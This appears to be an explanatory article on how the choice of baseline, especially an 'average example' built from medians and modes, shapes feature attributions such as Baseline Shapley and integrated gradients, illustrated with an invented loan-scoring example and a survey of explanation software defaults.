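# The Average Example as Default Foil: Median and Mode Baselines in Explanations of Model Predictions

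## Facts, foils and baselines

A machine-learning model for tabular data takes a row of features, such as a loan applicant's income, debt and housing, and returns a score or a class. Explainable AI studies how to explain to people why a model returned a given output. Many of its methods explain a prediction by comparing the row with a second row, the baseline, and reporting how much each feature contributes to the difference between the two predictions. When the user doesn't name a baseline, a common fallback is the average example. This is an artificial row, which may not match any real person, made up of the median of each numerical feature and the mode (the most frequent value) of each categorical one.

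Philosophical work on explanation gives a reason to treat the baseline as part of the question an explanation answers, rather than as a technical setting.

### Why this rather than that

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) drew on more than 250 social science publications and concluded that explanations are contrastive, because people ask why P happened instead of Q, even when they leave Q unsaid. Miller uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms, calling what occurred the fact and the alternative that did not occur the foil. For a model, the fact is the prediction being explained, and the foil is whatever the person contrasts it with.

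Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, uses a famine in India. A local peasant blames the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for not stocking reserves. The two explanations are compatible because the drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves explain why it struck India rather than other countries.

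Lipton proposes that a contrastive explanation cites a cause that made the difference, usually one that is present in the case with the effect and has no counterpart in the foil case. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis (a late complication of syphilis), but only if Jones did not also have syphilis.

Philosophers disagree about whether every why-question has a foil. Miller reports that Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber think some do not, because a curious person may simply want the unbroken causal chain behind a plain fact. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, argues that they all do, because anyone can read "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not-P?". That reading is little help to a designer who needs a default, because (as Miller reports Lipton's argument) explaining P rather than not-P amounts to listing all the causes of P. The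 dispute matters less for someone who has just been surprised or disappointed by a decision, because she very probably has an alternative in mind.

### Five loan applicants and two kinds of contrast

The following lender and its applicants are invented. Income and debt are in thousands. For renters, the model's score is income minus twice the debt; for owners, it is income minus debt. The lender approves any applicant who scores 35 or more.

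| Applicant | Income | Debt | Housing | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | rent | 12 | rejected |
| 2 | 30 | 6 | rent | 18 | rejected |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | own | 20 | rejected |
| 4 | 60 | 10 | rent | 40 | approved |
| 5 | 90 | 30 | own | 60 | approved |

Applicant 2 asks why the lender rejected her.

The obvious foil is approval. In the typology that Miller takes from Van Bouwel and Weber, this makes her question a P-contrast, where P is for property: why does this object have one property rather than another? An O-contrast, where O is for object, brings in someone else: why does this object have one property while that object has a different one? "Why did you reject me rather than approve me?" is a P-contrast. "Why did you reject me when you approved applicant 4?" is an O-contrast. (Their typology also has a contrast over time, which would fit an applicant whom the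 same lender approved last year.)

On Gijsbers's analysis, a P-contrast involves one thing to explain, which is why one outcome out of a set of alternatives came about. An O-contrast involves two, one for each case, so answering it means applying the same generalisation twice. For example, untreated syphilis leads to paresis, so Smith, who had it, developed paresis, and Jones, who had no syphilis, did not. Gijsbers thinks that many authors, including Lipton, confuse the two kinds of contrast because English uses "rather than" for both, and that the confusion does harm. In the loan example, one can explain why applicant 2 fell below the threshold of 35 by running the scoring rule once, which gives 18, but explaining how she differs from applicant 4 requires running it on both rows.

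People also use different contrasts for different purposes. Weber and Van Bouwel (2009), in *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts*, illustrate this with the fact that 61% of working-age Belgians had a job in 2006. One can compare that figure with an expected 64.4%, which was the European Union average, with the Union's target of 70%, or with the 74.3% that the Netherlands reached. Someone who compares it with the expected figure is surprised and wants to know which causes she overlooked. Someone who compares it with the target wants to fix the shortfall, and the Dutch figure shows her that the target is realistic. The wording of Applicant 2's short question doesn't show whether she is surprised or wants to know what to change before she applies again.

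### What the baseline does to her question

Write *f* for the model, *x* for the row that needs explaining and *b* for the baseline. The attribution of a feature is the share of the gap between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*b*) that a method assigns to that feature. The methods at issue here obey a sum rule:

A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*)

where A₁ to Aₙ are the attributions of the *n* features. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, note that the rule goes by three names: completeness, summation to delta and, in cooperative game theory, efficiency.

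The natural way to find out what a feature contributes is to run the model without it. But a neural network needs a value for every input, and removing one means retraining, so explanation methods simulate the feature's absence with a stand-in value, called a baseline. The baseline must be a legal input, which creates an ambiguity that never fully goes away. A debt of zero, for example, can mean either that debt is being left out or that the person owes nothing.

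Ancona and colleagues distinguish attributions relative to a baseline from local attributions, which need no second row because they describe how the output responds to tiny changes around the input. For applicant 2, the local attributions are the slopes of the renters' formula, +1 per unit of income and −2 per unit of debt. These slopes don't measure a gap between two scores, so the sum rule doesn't apply to them.

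Now take applicant 4 as the baseline. The gap is 18 − 40 = −22. Both applicants rent, so the same linear formula covers both rows, and each attribution is the feature's weight times the difference in its value. Income gets 1 × (30 − 60) = −30. Debt gets −2 × (6 − 10) = +8, since applicant 2 owes less. The two add up to −22. The same arithmetic with other renters as baselines gives this:

| Baseline for applicant 2 | Baseline's score | Gap | Income | Debt | Housing |
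|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 12 | +6 | +10 | −4 | 0 |
| Applicant 4 | 40 | −22 | −30 | +8 | 0 |
| A renter with no income and no debt | 0 | +18 | +30 | −12 | 0 |

Applicant 2's income counts heavily against her in one row and in her favour in the other two. All three rows are correct, and she and the model are the same in each. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reports the same effect for a neural network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a small chaotic model from weather science. The attributions came from integrated gradients, which averages the network's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. A second baseline gave a different picture of which variables mattered, and the paper explains this by the sum rule: "changing the baseline changes the question being answered".

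The housing column contains zeros because applicant 2 and all three baselines rent. Renting still lowers her score, since she would score 24 instead of 18 as an owner with the same income and debt. The zeros illustrate Lipton's point about Smith and Jones, that a circumstance both cases share can't account for the difference between them. Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's average slope by the difference between its actual and baseline values, so a feature with the same value in both gets an attribution of zero.

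If the baseline is an owner, housing receives an attribution again, and the gap is harder to divide among the features. With applicant 5 as the baseline, the gap is 18 − 60 = −42. We can divide it by starting from applicant 5's row and switching the features one at a time to applicant 2's values. Switching housing from owner to renter lowers the prediction by 30 points if it happens first, while the debt is still 30, but by only 6 if it happens last, after the debt has fallen to 6. The attribution to debt changes by a compensating amount, so the attributions sum to −42 in either order. The sum rule fixes only the total, so methods need a further principle to determine the shares, such as the Shapley value's average over all orders.

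None of these calculations answers applicant 2's question. She asked about approval, which depends on the threshold of 35, and that threshold appears nowhere in the attributions. The lender could try to include it by explaining the margin, which is the score minus 35. Her margin is −17 and applicant 4's is +5, but the gap is still −22 because the threshold, like any constant, cancels. The attributions explain why her score is 18 while another row's score is 40, or 12, or 0. That is an O-contrast whichever row is the baseline, but she asked for a P-contrast. With applicant 1 as the baseline, the lender would be comparing one rejected applicant's score with another's, and the answer would not involve approval at all. Explaining the yes-or-no decision instead of the score does bring the threshold back, but then the gap between applicants 1 and 2 is zero, so there is no difference to attribute.

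When a model chooses among several classes, a method can explain the difference between two classes' scores for the same input, as Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) do for images in *Contrastive Concept Importance*. They argue that attributions for a single class answer only "why P?", while attributions for the margin between two classes answer "why P rather than Q?". This helps when there are many classes and the user can name the one she expected. It doesn't remove the choice of baseline, though, if Sarpong and Commey (2026) are right in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every additive method needs a reference point, "implicitly or explicitly". The class foil and the baseline are separate choices. *Why this and not that?* (2025) makes a similar distinction in its logical framework, between finding what separates two given cases and finding why a single case satisfies one condition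 but not another.

Lipton offers a better defence of the swap. He argues that when we ask why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, we often care only about Smith. We would like to compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed healthy, but nobody can observe that world, so we use Jones as a surrogate. On this view, comparing applicant 2 with applicant 4 could be a good way to answer a question about applicant 2 alone, as long as the two are alike in most respects. The defence is even stronger for models than for people, because a model's input contains only feature values. If applicant 2 had an income of 60 and a debt of 10, their row would be identical to applicant 4's.

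I̶t̶ still leaves a choice open.

Many different rows fit the description "approved". Applicant 2 would reach exactly 35 with an income of 47 and her present debt, or with an income of 41 if she also owned her home, and applicants 4 and 5 were approved with other combinations of values. Her question doesn't specify which of these rows to compare her with. Using a baseline means comparing her with one particular row, which could equally be one that the lender would reject.

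Whoever wrote or ran the software usually picks the baseline. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of tests for attribution methods, uses all zeros unless otherwise specified, because people typically consider zero neutral. Ancona and colleagues defend zero because a network's output for it is often close to zero, and call the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary". In the loan example, a renter with no income and no debt scores zero. Telling a rejected applicant that her income earned her 30 points compared with having none, however, does little to address her complaint. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, including the population mean and rows drawn from the training data. They describe the reference as the answer to "Compared to what?" and want studies to report which one they used.

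Working out the foil from the question alone is hard. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (Borg and Bex, 2021) does this for systems that reason with explicit arguments, because these systems record which arguments conflict, and those conflicts indicate the foil. A scoring formula has no such record. Any row can serve as its baseline, and the attributions will still add up correctly.

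A default baseline is a foil that nobody explicitly chose, and the applicant may never learn that it was used. This would matter little if people who ask why usually have the typical case in mind, as in Weber and Van Bouwel's example, where the European average served as the expected figure. It would also matter little if all sensible defaults gave similar attributions. The average example seems more likely than a row of zeros to match the case people have in mind, but how likely depends on what sort of applicant the medians and modes produce.

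## Building the average example from medians and modes

To build the average example, the lender needs a table of past cases. With the five loan applicants, the recipe of medians and modes gives this:

| Feature | Values in the table | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 20, 30, 40, 60, 90 | median 40 |
| Debt | 4, 6, 10, 20, 30 | median 10 |
| Housing | rent three times, own twice | mode rent |

The result is a renter with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, who matches none of the five applicants. Applicant 3 has the same income but owns her home and owes twice as much, and applicant 4 has the same debt but earns 60. The lender's formula gives the new row a score of 40 − 2 × 10 = 20, which leads to a rejection. Because the method treats each column separately, it can also combine values that no real person could have together.

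The choice of table affects the baseline. If the lender used only the three rejected applicants, the recipe would return an income of 30, a debt of 6 and rent, which is applicant 2's row. Her explanation would then compare her with herself, so every attribution would be zero.

Ties can matter too. Without applicant 1, four rows remain and each median is the midpoint of the two middle values, so income becomes 50 and debt becomes 15. By the same rule, the median number of dependants in a table can be 1.5. Two of the four applicants rent and two own, so housing has no single mode and somebody has to pick one. The average example scores 20 and fails if it is a renter, but scores 35 and just passes if it is an owner. Exact ties are rare in a large table, but near ties are not, and a few new rows can then change the baseline's category.

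### Why the median and the mode

Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019) defend the recipe in detail in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*. Their method searches for altered versions of an input, which requires a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent. They define a feature's base value as the one that carries no signal or is the least interesting. An earlier version of the method used 0 for every feature, which they consider unrealistic for many datasets.

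They would prefer users to supply the base values and the allowed range of each feature, because that should give the most useful explanations. The method uses medians and modes when a table has too many features for that, or when the user knows too little about them.

For numerical features they choose the median, which they say is "possibly" the least interesting value. The median also resists outliers. If applicant 5 earned 900 instead of 90, the mean income would jump from 48 to 210, but the median would stay at 40. Sparse features, which are 0 in most rows, are another reason to use the median. If four applicants have no past bankruptcies and the fifth has three, the median is 0, while the mean is 0.6, which is not a possible number of bankruptcies.

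For categorical features, Dhurandhar and colleagues use the mode because, in information theory, the most frequent value is the least informative. An outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information, so more frequent outcomes carry less. Three applicants in five rent and the other two own, so learning that someone rents gives 0.74 bits and learning that someone owns gives 1.32. The paper gives the example of health records, where most people probably don't have cancer, so having cancer stands out and is more likely to draw the user's attention.

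This is a reasonable account of what would surprise a person who reads the table, but it is less clear whether it also identifies the value that matters least to the model. Renting is the unsurprising value in the lender's data, yet the formula counts a renter's debt twice. The paper's experiments don't settle the question, because they compare the whole method with LIME, a popular rival, on five datasets but never try different base values on the same dataset. Dhurandhar and colleagues used medians and modes on four of the datasets and set every base value to 0 on the fifth, which describes the smell of 476 molecules with 4,869 features.

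### Placing categories by how rare they are

A search that moves features towards or away from their base values needs a notion of distance. Numbers already have one, but "rent" is not nearer to "own" than to "lives with parents". Dhurandhar and colleagues solve this with what they call the frequency map approach, which places every category on a scale from 0 to 1 according to how rare it is. If a category occurs *c* times and the most frequent one occurs *c*_max times, its position is

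*r* = (*c*_max − *c*) / (*c*_max − 1)

The mode always lands on 0, which makes it the base value, and a category that occurs only once lands on 1. In the paper's example, a feature has three values:

| Category | Count | Calculation | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | (11 − 11) / 10 | 0 |
| B | 6 | (11 − 6) / 10 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | (11 − 1) / 10 | 1 |

The search can then treat the category as an ordinary number. Since the model accepts only actual categories, the method rounds the number to the nearest category's position before each query. Values below 0.25 become A, those between 0.25 and 0.75 become B, and those above 0.75 become C.

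The formula divides by *c*_max − 1, which keeps a category near the mode if it is almost as common. Dhurandhar and colleagues want this because they regard two almost equally frequent values as about equally interesting. With counts of 11 and 10, for example, the less common category is placed at 0.1. Dividing by the difference between the largest and smallest counts, a more obvious choice, would always place the rarest category at 1, even in this example.

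The formula has some odd consequences, though. The distance depends on the size of the table as well as on how common the category is. In the loan data, owning is at (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 0.5, but with 500 applicants in the same proportions, 300 renters and 200 owners, it would be at 100/299, or about 0.33. Two categories with equal counts also share a position, so they can't be distinguished by rounding. And two rare categories end up close together even if they have nothing else in common.

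The paper also describes an alternative that imposes no order on the categories. It gives each category its own coordinate, treats a fractional mixture as a set of probabilities, and averages the model's outputs over categories drawn from that mixture. Dhurandhar and colleagues say this method is better grounded in theory, but it takes many more queries to the model, and they used the frequency map in their experiments.

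### Numbers that are really codes

Some columns look numerical but contain codes. One of the paper's datasets, with 10,459 rows, comes from a challenge on explainable credit decisions run by the scoring company FICO. It contains the special values −7, −8 and −9, which Dhurandhar and colleagues changed to 0. They don't explain in the paper what the codes mean.

Codes like these often mark missing values, and changing them to 0 may do less than it appears to. Suppose two more people apply to the lender, which doesn't know their debts and enters −9 for both. In order, the debts are now −9, −9, 4, 6, 10, 20 and 30, and the median has fallen from 10 to 6. If the lender changes the two codes to 0, they are still the two smallest values, so the median is still 6. It returns to 10 only if the lender leaves the unknown debts out of the calculation. (The mean would be 7.4 with the codes, 10 with zeros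 and 14 with the unknown debts left out.)

Categories that software stores as numbers cause a different problem. SHAP is a widely used open-source library that computes Shapley values. Its example notebook *Census income classification with scikit-learn* builds a baseline by taking the median of every column, including occupation, which the data represent as a number. The median of such a column depends on the order in which somebody numbered the categories.

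Taking the median of numeric category codes usually does no harm when there are only two categories, because the median of a column of zeros and ones is also its mode unless there is a tie. With three categories, the median can be the rarest one. For example, if 0 stands for renting, 1 for living with parents and 2 for owning, and these groups contain four, two and five applicants, the sixth of the eleven values in order is a 1. The median applicant therefore lives with her parents, although only two of the eleven applicants do.

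Splitting the housing status column into three yes-or-no columns, a common way to prepare categories for a model, doesn't help if the medians are taken afterwards. No group includes more than half of the eleven applicants, so all three medians are 0 and the average example has no housing status. Taking the mode of the original column and then encoding it avoids this problem.

### Means, medoids and cluster centres

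The simplest variant of the recipe replaces medians with means. For the five applicants that gives an income of 48, a debt of 14 and rent. This row scores 20, the same as the median row, so applicant 2's score of 18 is 2 below the baseline in both cases. But the gap splits differently between income and debt, because her distance from the baseline changes on both features.

A medoid is the real row with the smallest total distance to all the others. Because somebody in the table had those values, the combination can't be impossible. But the lender has to decide how to measure distance. One way is to add up the difference in income, the difference in debt, and 1 if the housing differs. By that measure the medoid is applicant 3, with a total of 153 against 156 for applicant 2. Income dominates this sum because its numbers are larger. If the lender first divides each numerical difference by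 the range of its column (70 for income and 26 for debt), the medoid is applicant 4, with 5.25 against 5.26 for applicant 2. Applicant 3 was rejected and applicant 4 was approved, so the choice of scale determines whether the explanation uses a rejected or an approved applicant for comparison.

Cluster centres allow for more than one typical case. The k-means algorithm assigns each row to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the mean of its rows, and repeats until nothing changes. K-prototypes extends this to mixed tables by using modes for the categorical columns. If there is only one cluster, its centre is the average example built from means and modes. With two clusters based on raw income and debt, applicants 1 to 3 form one group and applicants 4 and 5 form the other.

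| Variant | Income | Debt | Housing | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medians and mode | 40 | 10 | rent | 20 | rejected |
| Means and mode | 48 | 14 | rent | 20 | rejected |
| Medoid, raw units | 40 | 20 | own | 20 | rejected |
| Medoid, scaled by range | 60 | 10 | rent | 40 | approved |
| First of two cluster centres | 30 | 10 | rent | 10 | rejected |
| Second of two cluster centres | 75 | 20 | tie | 35 or 55 | approved |

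Five applicants are too few for a realistic test, and the variants may lie closer together in a larger dataset. Still, the phrase "the average applicant" needs care, because it could describe any row in this table and the rows have different scores. Two cluster centres also form a small reference distribution, so a method that uses both averages over two comparisons.

### What current software does

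Official documentation recommends the median row more often than software applies it by default.

Google advises users of Vertex AI, its cloud service for training and running models, to start with a single baseline of medians when explaining custom-trained models on tabular data. It also lists minimums, maximums and random values as options. Its sample code takes the median of every column in the training data, as the SHAP notebook does. But a user who supplies no baseline gets a row of zeros, according to Google's instructions for configuring explanations. For tabular models that Vertex AI builds automatically (AutoML), it also configures the explanations, and the instructions don't state which baseline it uses.

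If a median baseline gives a high approximation error, or if the outputs for the input and the baseline differ by less than 0.05, Google Cloud suggests trying random values, then a pair of baselines made of the minimums and the maximums. This treats the baseline partly as a setting to adjust until the error and the output difference are acceptable. But a new baseline also changes what the input is compared with, and Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression* warns that attributions and their interpretation may change significantly as a result. That page uses the median duration of a bike ride as an example of a meaningful baseline. However, duration is what the model in the example predicts, and a row of median inputs won't necessarily produce the median prediction.

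AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability*, which covers Amazon SageMaker Clarify, comes closest to describing the full method. It says that a baseline with very little information is often desirable, and gives as an example an average instance with medians or means for numerical features and modes for categorical ones. If the user provides no baseline, Clarify instead computes one with k-means or K-prototypes. According to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on July 30, 2026, and now directs users who want attributions to the SHAP library, which Clarify already used internally.

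SHAP's general-purpose Kernel SHAP explainer has no default baseline, so users must pass in background data. For small problems, this can be the whole training set. For larger ones, SHAP's documentation suggests a single reference value or a k-means summary. The median row in the census notebook is one way to follow that suggestion. For models made of decision trees, SHAP can work without background data. *Census income classification with XGBoost* explains that the software infers the background from the coverage of the trees, meaning how much of the training data passed through each branch. The comparison is then with a distribution rather than a single baseline row.

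Alibi, a library from Seldon, is the only tool here that uses medians by default. Its contrastive explainer implements an earlier version of the method by Dhurandhar and colleagues. Seldon's *alibi.explainers.cem* lists "median" as the default way to estimate each feature's no-information value from training data, with the mean as the alternative. Seldon's *CEM* calls this a naive way to infer the value and says that domain knowledge is very important for most applications. It recommends the explainer for images and for tables without categorical features, so modes aren't needed.

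Other parts of Alibi work differently. According to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.shap_wrappers*, its version of Kernel SHAP takes background data and summarises them only if the user requests it. It then uses k-means, or a subsample if the user has named categorical features. For integrated gradients, Seldon's *Integrated gradients for MNIST* uses black images, in which every pixel is zero, as the baseline.

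| Tool | If the user supplies no baseline | What the documentation suggests or shows |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex AI, custom-trained models | zeros | start with medians |
| SageMaker Clarify | k-means or K-prototypes | medians or means, with modes |
| SHAP, Kernel SHAP | no default, background data required | training set, single reference value or k-means |
| SHAP, tree models | background inferred from the trees | no background data needed |
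| Alibi, contrastive explainer | medians, estimated from training data | domain knowledge where possible |
| Alibi, Kernel SHAP | no default, background data required | optional k-means or subsample |

Several other packages favour samples of real rows. The example in InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations* passes in all 455 training rows, which triggers a warning that so many could slow the calculation. ModelOriented's *Kernel SHAP*, the manual for an R package, describes a typical background of 50 to 500 training rows, or a single row of "off" values when the data have natural "off" values, as images of handwritten digits do. TrustyAI offers k-means centres and random samples, and can also generate background rows for which the model returns an output the user has chosen.

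A user who wants the average example therefore usually has to build it. This takes one line of code for a purely numerical table, which may be part of the method's appeal. For a mixed table, the same line can return the median of an occupation code without raising an error.

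## Attributing a prediction against the average example

Applicant 2 scores 18 and the lender's average example scores 20, so the gap to divide among income, debt and housing is −2. Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients are two common methods for dividing it. They often agree on tabular data, and both give zero to any feature that has the same value for the applicant and the average example. That rule affects what applicant 2 learns far more than the choice of method does.

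### Switching features one at a time

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, define Baseline Shapley with mixed rows. For any set of features *S*, the method runs the model on a row that has the applicant's values for the features in *S* and the baseline's values for all the others:

*v*(*S*) = *f*(*x* for the features in *S*, *b* for the rest)

Switching feature *i* to the applicant's value then changes the prediction by *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*). Averaged over all orders of the *n* features, this change is the feature's Shapley value:

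Aᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out feature *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in the set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. Three features can be ordered in six ways, so the weight is 1/3 when *i* goes first, 1/3 when it goes last, and 1/6 for each of the two features that can come before it when it goes second.

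For applicant 2, the mixed rows are these:

| Features switched to applicant 2's values | Income | Debt | Housing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | rent | 20 |
| Income | 30 | 10 | rent | 10 |
| Debt | 40 | 6 | rent | 28 |
| Income and debt | 30 | 6 | rent | 18 |

There are eight possible sets, but housing is "rent" in both the instance and the average example, so switching it changes nothing and the other four rows repeat these. Switching income lowers the score by 10 and switching debt raises it by 8, in either order. The attributions are therefore −10 for income, +8 for debt and 0 for housing.

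The averaging makes a difference for applicant 3, an owner with an income of 40 and a debt of 20. If debt switches first, the score falls from 20 to 0, and the switch to owning then brings it back to 20. If housing switches first, the score rises from 20 to 30, and the extra debt then brings it down to 20. Debt therefore gets −15, the average of −20 and −10, and housing gets +15, the average of +20 and +10. These contributions cancel, so applicant 3 has the same score as the average example even though neither contribution is zero.

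Twenty features produce just over a million mixed rows, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample. The calculation can leave out features that match the baseline, so if ten of the twenty match, 1,024 mixed rows remain.

Users of the SHAP library can compute these attributions without separate software. According to the library's documentation, Kernel SHAP simulates a missing feature by replacing it with the values it takes in the background data. If the background is a single row, the replacement always comes from that row, and the mixed rows are the same as in Baseline Shapley. Passing in the average example as a one-row background therefore gives the same attributions as Baseline Shapley, apart from any sampling error.

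### What the axioms settle

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff or cost among players. Their main selling point is a uniqueness theorem. It lists properties that a fair division should have, called axioms, and proves that only one method has them all. Sundararajan and Najmi discuss seven axioms for explanations:

| Axiom | In plain words | Baseline Shapley | Integrated gradients |
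|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The attributions add up to the gap (the sum rule) | yes | yes |
| Dummy | A feature that the model never uses gets zero | yes | yes |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable features get equal attributions if their values are equal in the input and also equal in the baseline | yes | yes |
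| Affine scale invariance | Changing a feature's unit or zero point makes no difference | yes | yes |
| Demand monotonicity | If the score never falls as a feature rises, raising the applicant's value never lowers that feature's attribution | yes | no |
| Proportionality | If the baseline is all zeros and only the sum of the features matters, attributions are proportional to the features' values | no | yes |

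The original theorem relies on the first four axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that infinitely many methods satisfy all four when features are continuous. To restore uniqueness, they treat explanation as a cost-sharing problem, in which several users divide the cost of a service, and borrow theorems from economics. Adding affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity leaves only Baseline Shapley (given some minor technical conditions), while adding affine scale invariance and proportionality leaves only integrated gradients.

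A well-known alternative to Baseline Shapley violates the dummy axiom. It fills in missing features with values that typically accompany the applicant's other values, so an unused feature can get credit because it is correlated with a used one. Sundararajan and Najmi tested this on a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients, that used only three of its ten features. The alternative gave the seven unused features non-zero attributions, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

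The scope of the uniqueness result is open to some dispute. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, object that the economic theorems assume functions that are positive, smooth and never decreasing, and that neural networks often don't meet these conditions. Their objection about decreasing functions seems too harsh, because Sundararajan and Najmi's proof rewrites a function as the difference between two non-decreasing ones. But that step requires bounded slopes. A decision tree's output jumps, so trees seem to fall outside the theorem, although Baseline Shapley can still be calculated for them.

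A larger limitation is that the theorem takes the baseline as given. All the axioms that single out Baseline Shapley also hold if the lender compares applicant 2 with applicant 4 or with a row of zeros. Uniqueness therefore supports a particular way of dividing −2, but not the choice of the average applicant as the baseline.

There is still a technical reason to pair Baseline Shapley with medians. The method uses only the model's scores for the mixed rows, so its attributions are the same whether the lender records income or the logarithm of income, provided that the model and the baseline are converted to match. With an odd number of rows, the median of the logarithms is the logarithm of the median, so a baseline of medians meets this condition, while a baseline of means doesn't.

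### Moving all the features together

Integrated gradients replaces the separate switches with a straight line. At a fraction α of the way along it, every feature has covered that fraction of its own distance. In symbols, the feature's total change times its average slope is:

Aᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*b* + α(*x* − *b*)) dα

For applicant 2, the slopes never change because every point on the line represents a renter. Income gets −10 × 1 = −10, debt gets −4 × −2 = +8, and housing gets 0, as before.

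Sundararajan and Najmi connect Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients by dividing each feature's change into many small steps and treating each step as a separate player. As the steps shrink, the path traced by taking them in random order gets closer to a straight line, and the Shapley values approach integrated gradients if the model is smooth. Schut and colleagues instead connect the methods by switching features in groups. Groups of one feature give Baseline Shapley, and a single group of all the features gives integrated gradients.

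Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, worked out when the two methods give different results for tabular data. The methods agree if the model is a sum of smooth effects, one for each feature, even if it also includes simple products of different features, such as *x*₁*x*₂. They can differ for other interactions, including *x*₁*x*₂² and the larger of two features.

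Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley agree on the lender's formula if the software stores renting as *h* = 0 and owning as *h* = 1. The score is then income − 2 × debt + *h* × debt, and both methods give applicant 3 the same −15 and +15. But integrated gradients also depends on the scores along the straight line from a renter to an owner, which belong to impossible applicants partway between renting and owning. Replacing *h* with *h*² in the model would change only those applicants' scores, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Baseline Shapley would still give −15 and +15, while integrated gradients would give about −16.7 and +16.7.

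Two small examples from Sundararajan and Najmi show larger differences. Both use a baseline of zeros and an input with the values 5 and 1. If the model cubes the sum of the two features, the prediction is 216. Integrated gradients divides it into 180 and 36, in the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs, and Baseline Shapley divides it into 170 and 46. If the model instead returns the smaller of the two values, the prediction is 1. Integrated gradients gives all of it to the second feature, which is the smaller one along the whole line. Baseline Shapley gives each feature 0.5, because the minimum stays at 0 until both have switched. (The February 2020 version of their paper prints 2.5 and −1.5 here. Those figures come from leaving an absent feature out of the minimum altogether, whereas their own definition sets it to the baseline value of 0.)

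Feng and colleagues also ran simulations. They generated 10,000 rows from a known formula with added noise, trained neural networks on them, and explained 100 inputs with both methods. They set the reference point to 0.5 for every feature, the median of the distribution they drew from, so this was in effect a test with the average example. When the formula only added up separate effects, the methods should have agreed exactly, but they differed slightly because the trained networks only approximated the formula. Formulas with interactions produced larger differences, which Feng and colleagues judged "not excessively big". They recommend Baseline Shapley mainly because it also works for decision trees, whose predictions are flat between jumps and so have no useful slopes.

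### What happens to features that match

Applicant 2's housing gets zero, as it did against other renters, even though owning would raise her score. Baseline Shapley, like integrated gradients, gives zero to any feature that matches the baseline, because switching that feature to its baseline value never changes the score. This rule follows from the way many methods define their task. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, describe attribution as dividing a difference in output according to each feature's difference in input, and they fit fourteen methods into a framework based on that description.

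Against the average example, the five applicants get these attributions, and the two methods agree on all of them:

| Applicant | Gap | Income | Debt | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rents) | −8 | −20 | +12 | 0 |
| 2 (rents) | −2 | −10 | +8 | 0 |
| 3 (owns) | 0 | 0 | −15 | +15 |
| 4 (rents) | +20 | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (owns) | +40 | +50 | −30 | +20 |

The lender counts a renter's debt twice, but no renter could discover this from her own explanation, because the rule appears only as a bonus for the two owners. Using the mode as the baseline makes this as common as possible, since the most common category gives a zero attribution to the largest number of people. The median has a similar effect for numerical features. If a feature has a constant weight, the median minimizes the total size of its attributions across the table.

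A zero can also mean that the model ignores the feature. If the lender added a column for each applicant's shoe size and the formula never used it, applicant 2 would see the same zero for shoe size as for housing. This could matter because banks have to give reasons when they turn people down. Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo point to research that uses Baseline Shapley to explain such decisions. If the lender lists the features with negative attributions as its reasons, applicant 2's list contains only her income.

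Her zero for housing also depends on a narrow majority. If owning were the mode and the medians stayed the same, housing would get −8, debt would get +6 and income would stay at −10. The model's prediction for her would not change, but the lender would now have two reasons to list, income and housing.

A feature gets zero attribution when its value matches the average example's, which happens most often with sparse features. In the Adult Income data, a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, capital gain is zero for over 90% of people, so it is also zero for the average example. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, explained a surprisingly low prediction for someone with a lot of education and no capital gain. Capital gain got an attribution of −0.03 when they averaged over comparisons with the real data, but −0.79 when they drew each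 reference value uniformly from its whole range, because almost every reference then had some capital gain.

Against the average example, capital gain would get an attribution of zero. That seems more sensible than −0.79, which Merrick and Taly regard as the product of irrelevant comparisons, since few people would explain an ordinary salary by the absence of a windfall. But the explanation then omits capital gain, even though a high value raises this model's score dramatically. Someone who reads only explanations for typical people would never learn that the model uses it.

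### A hiring model that prefers men

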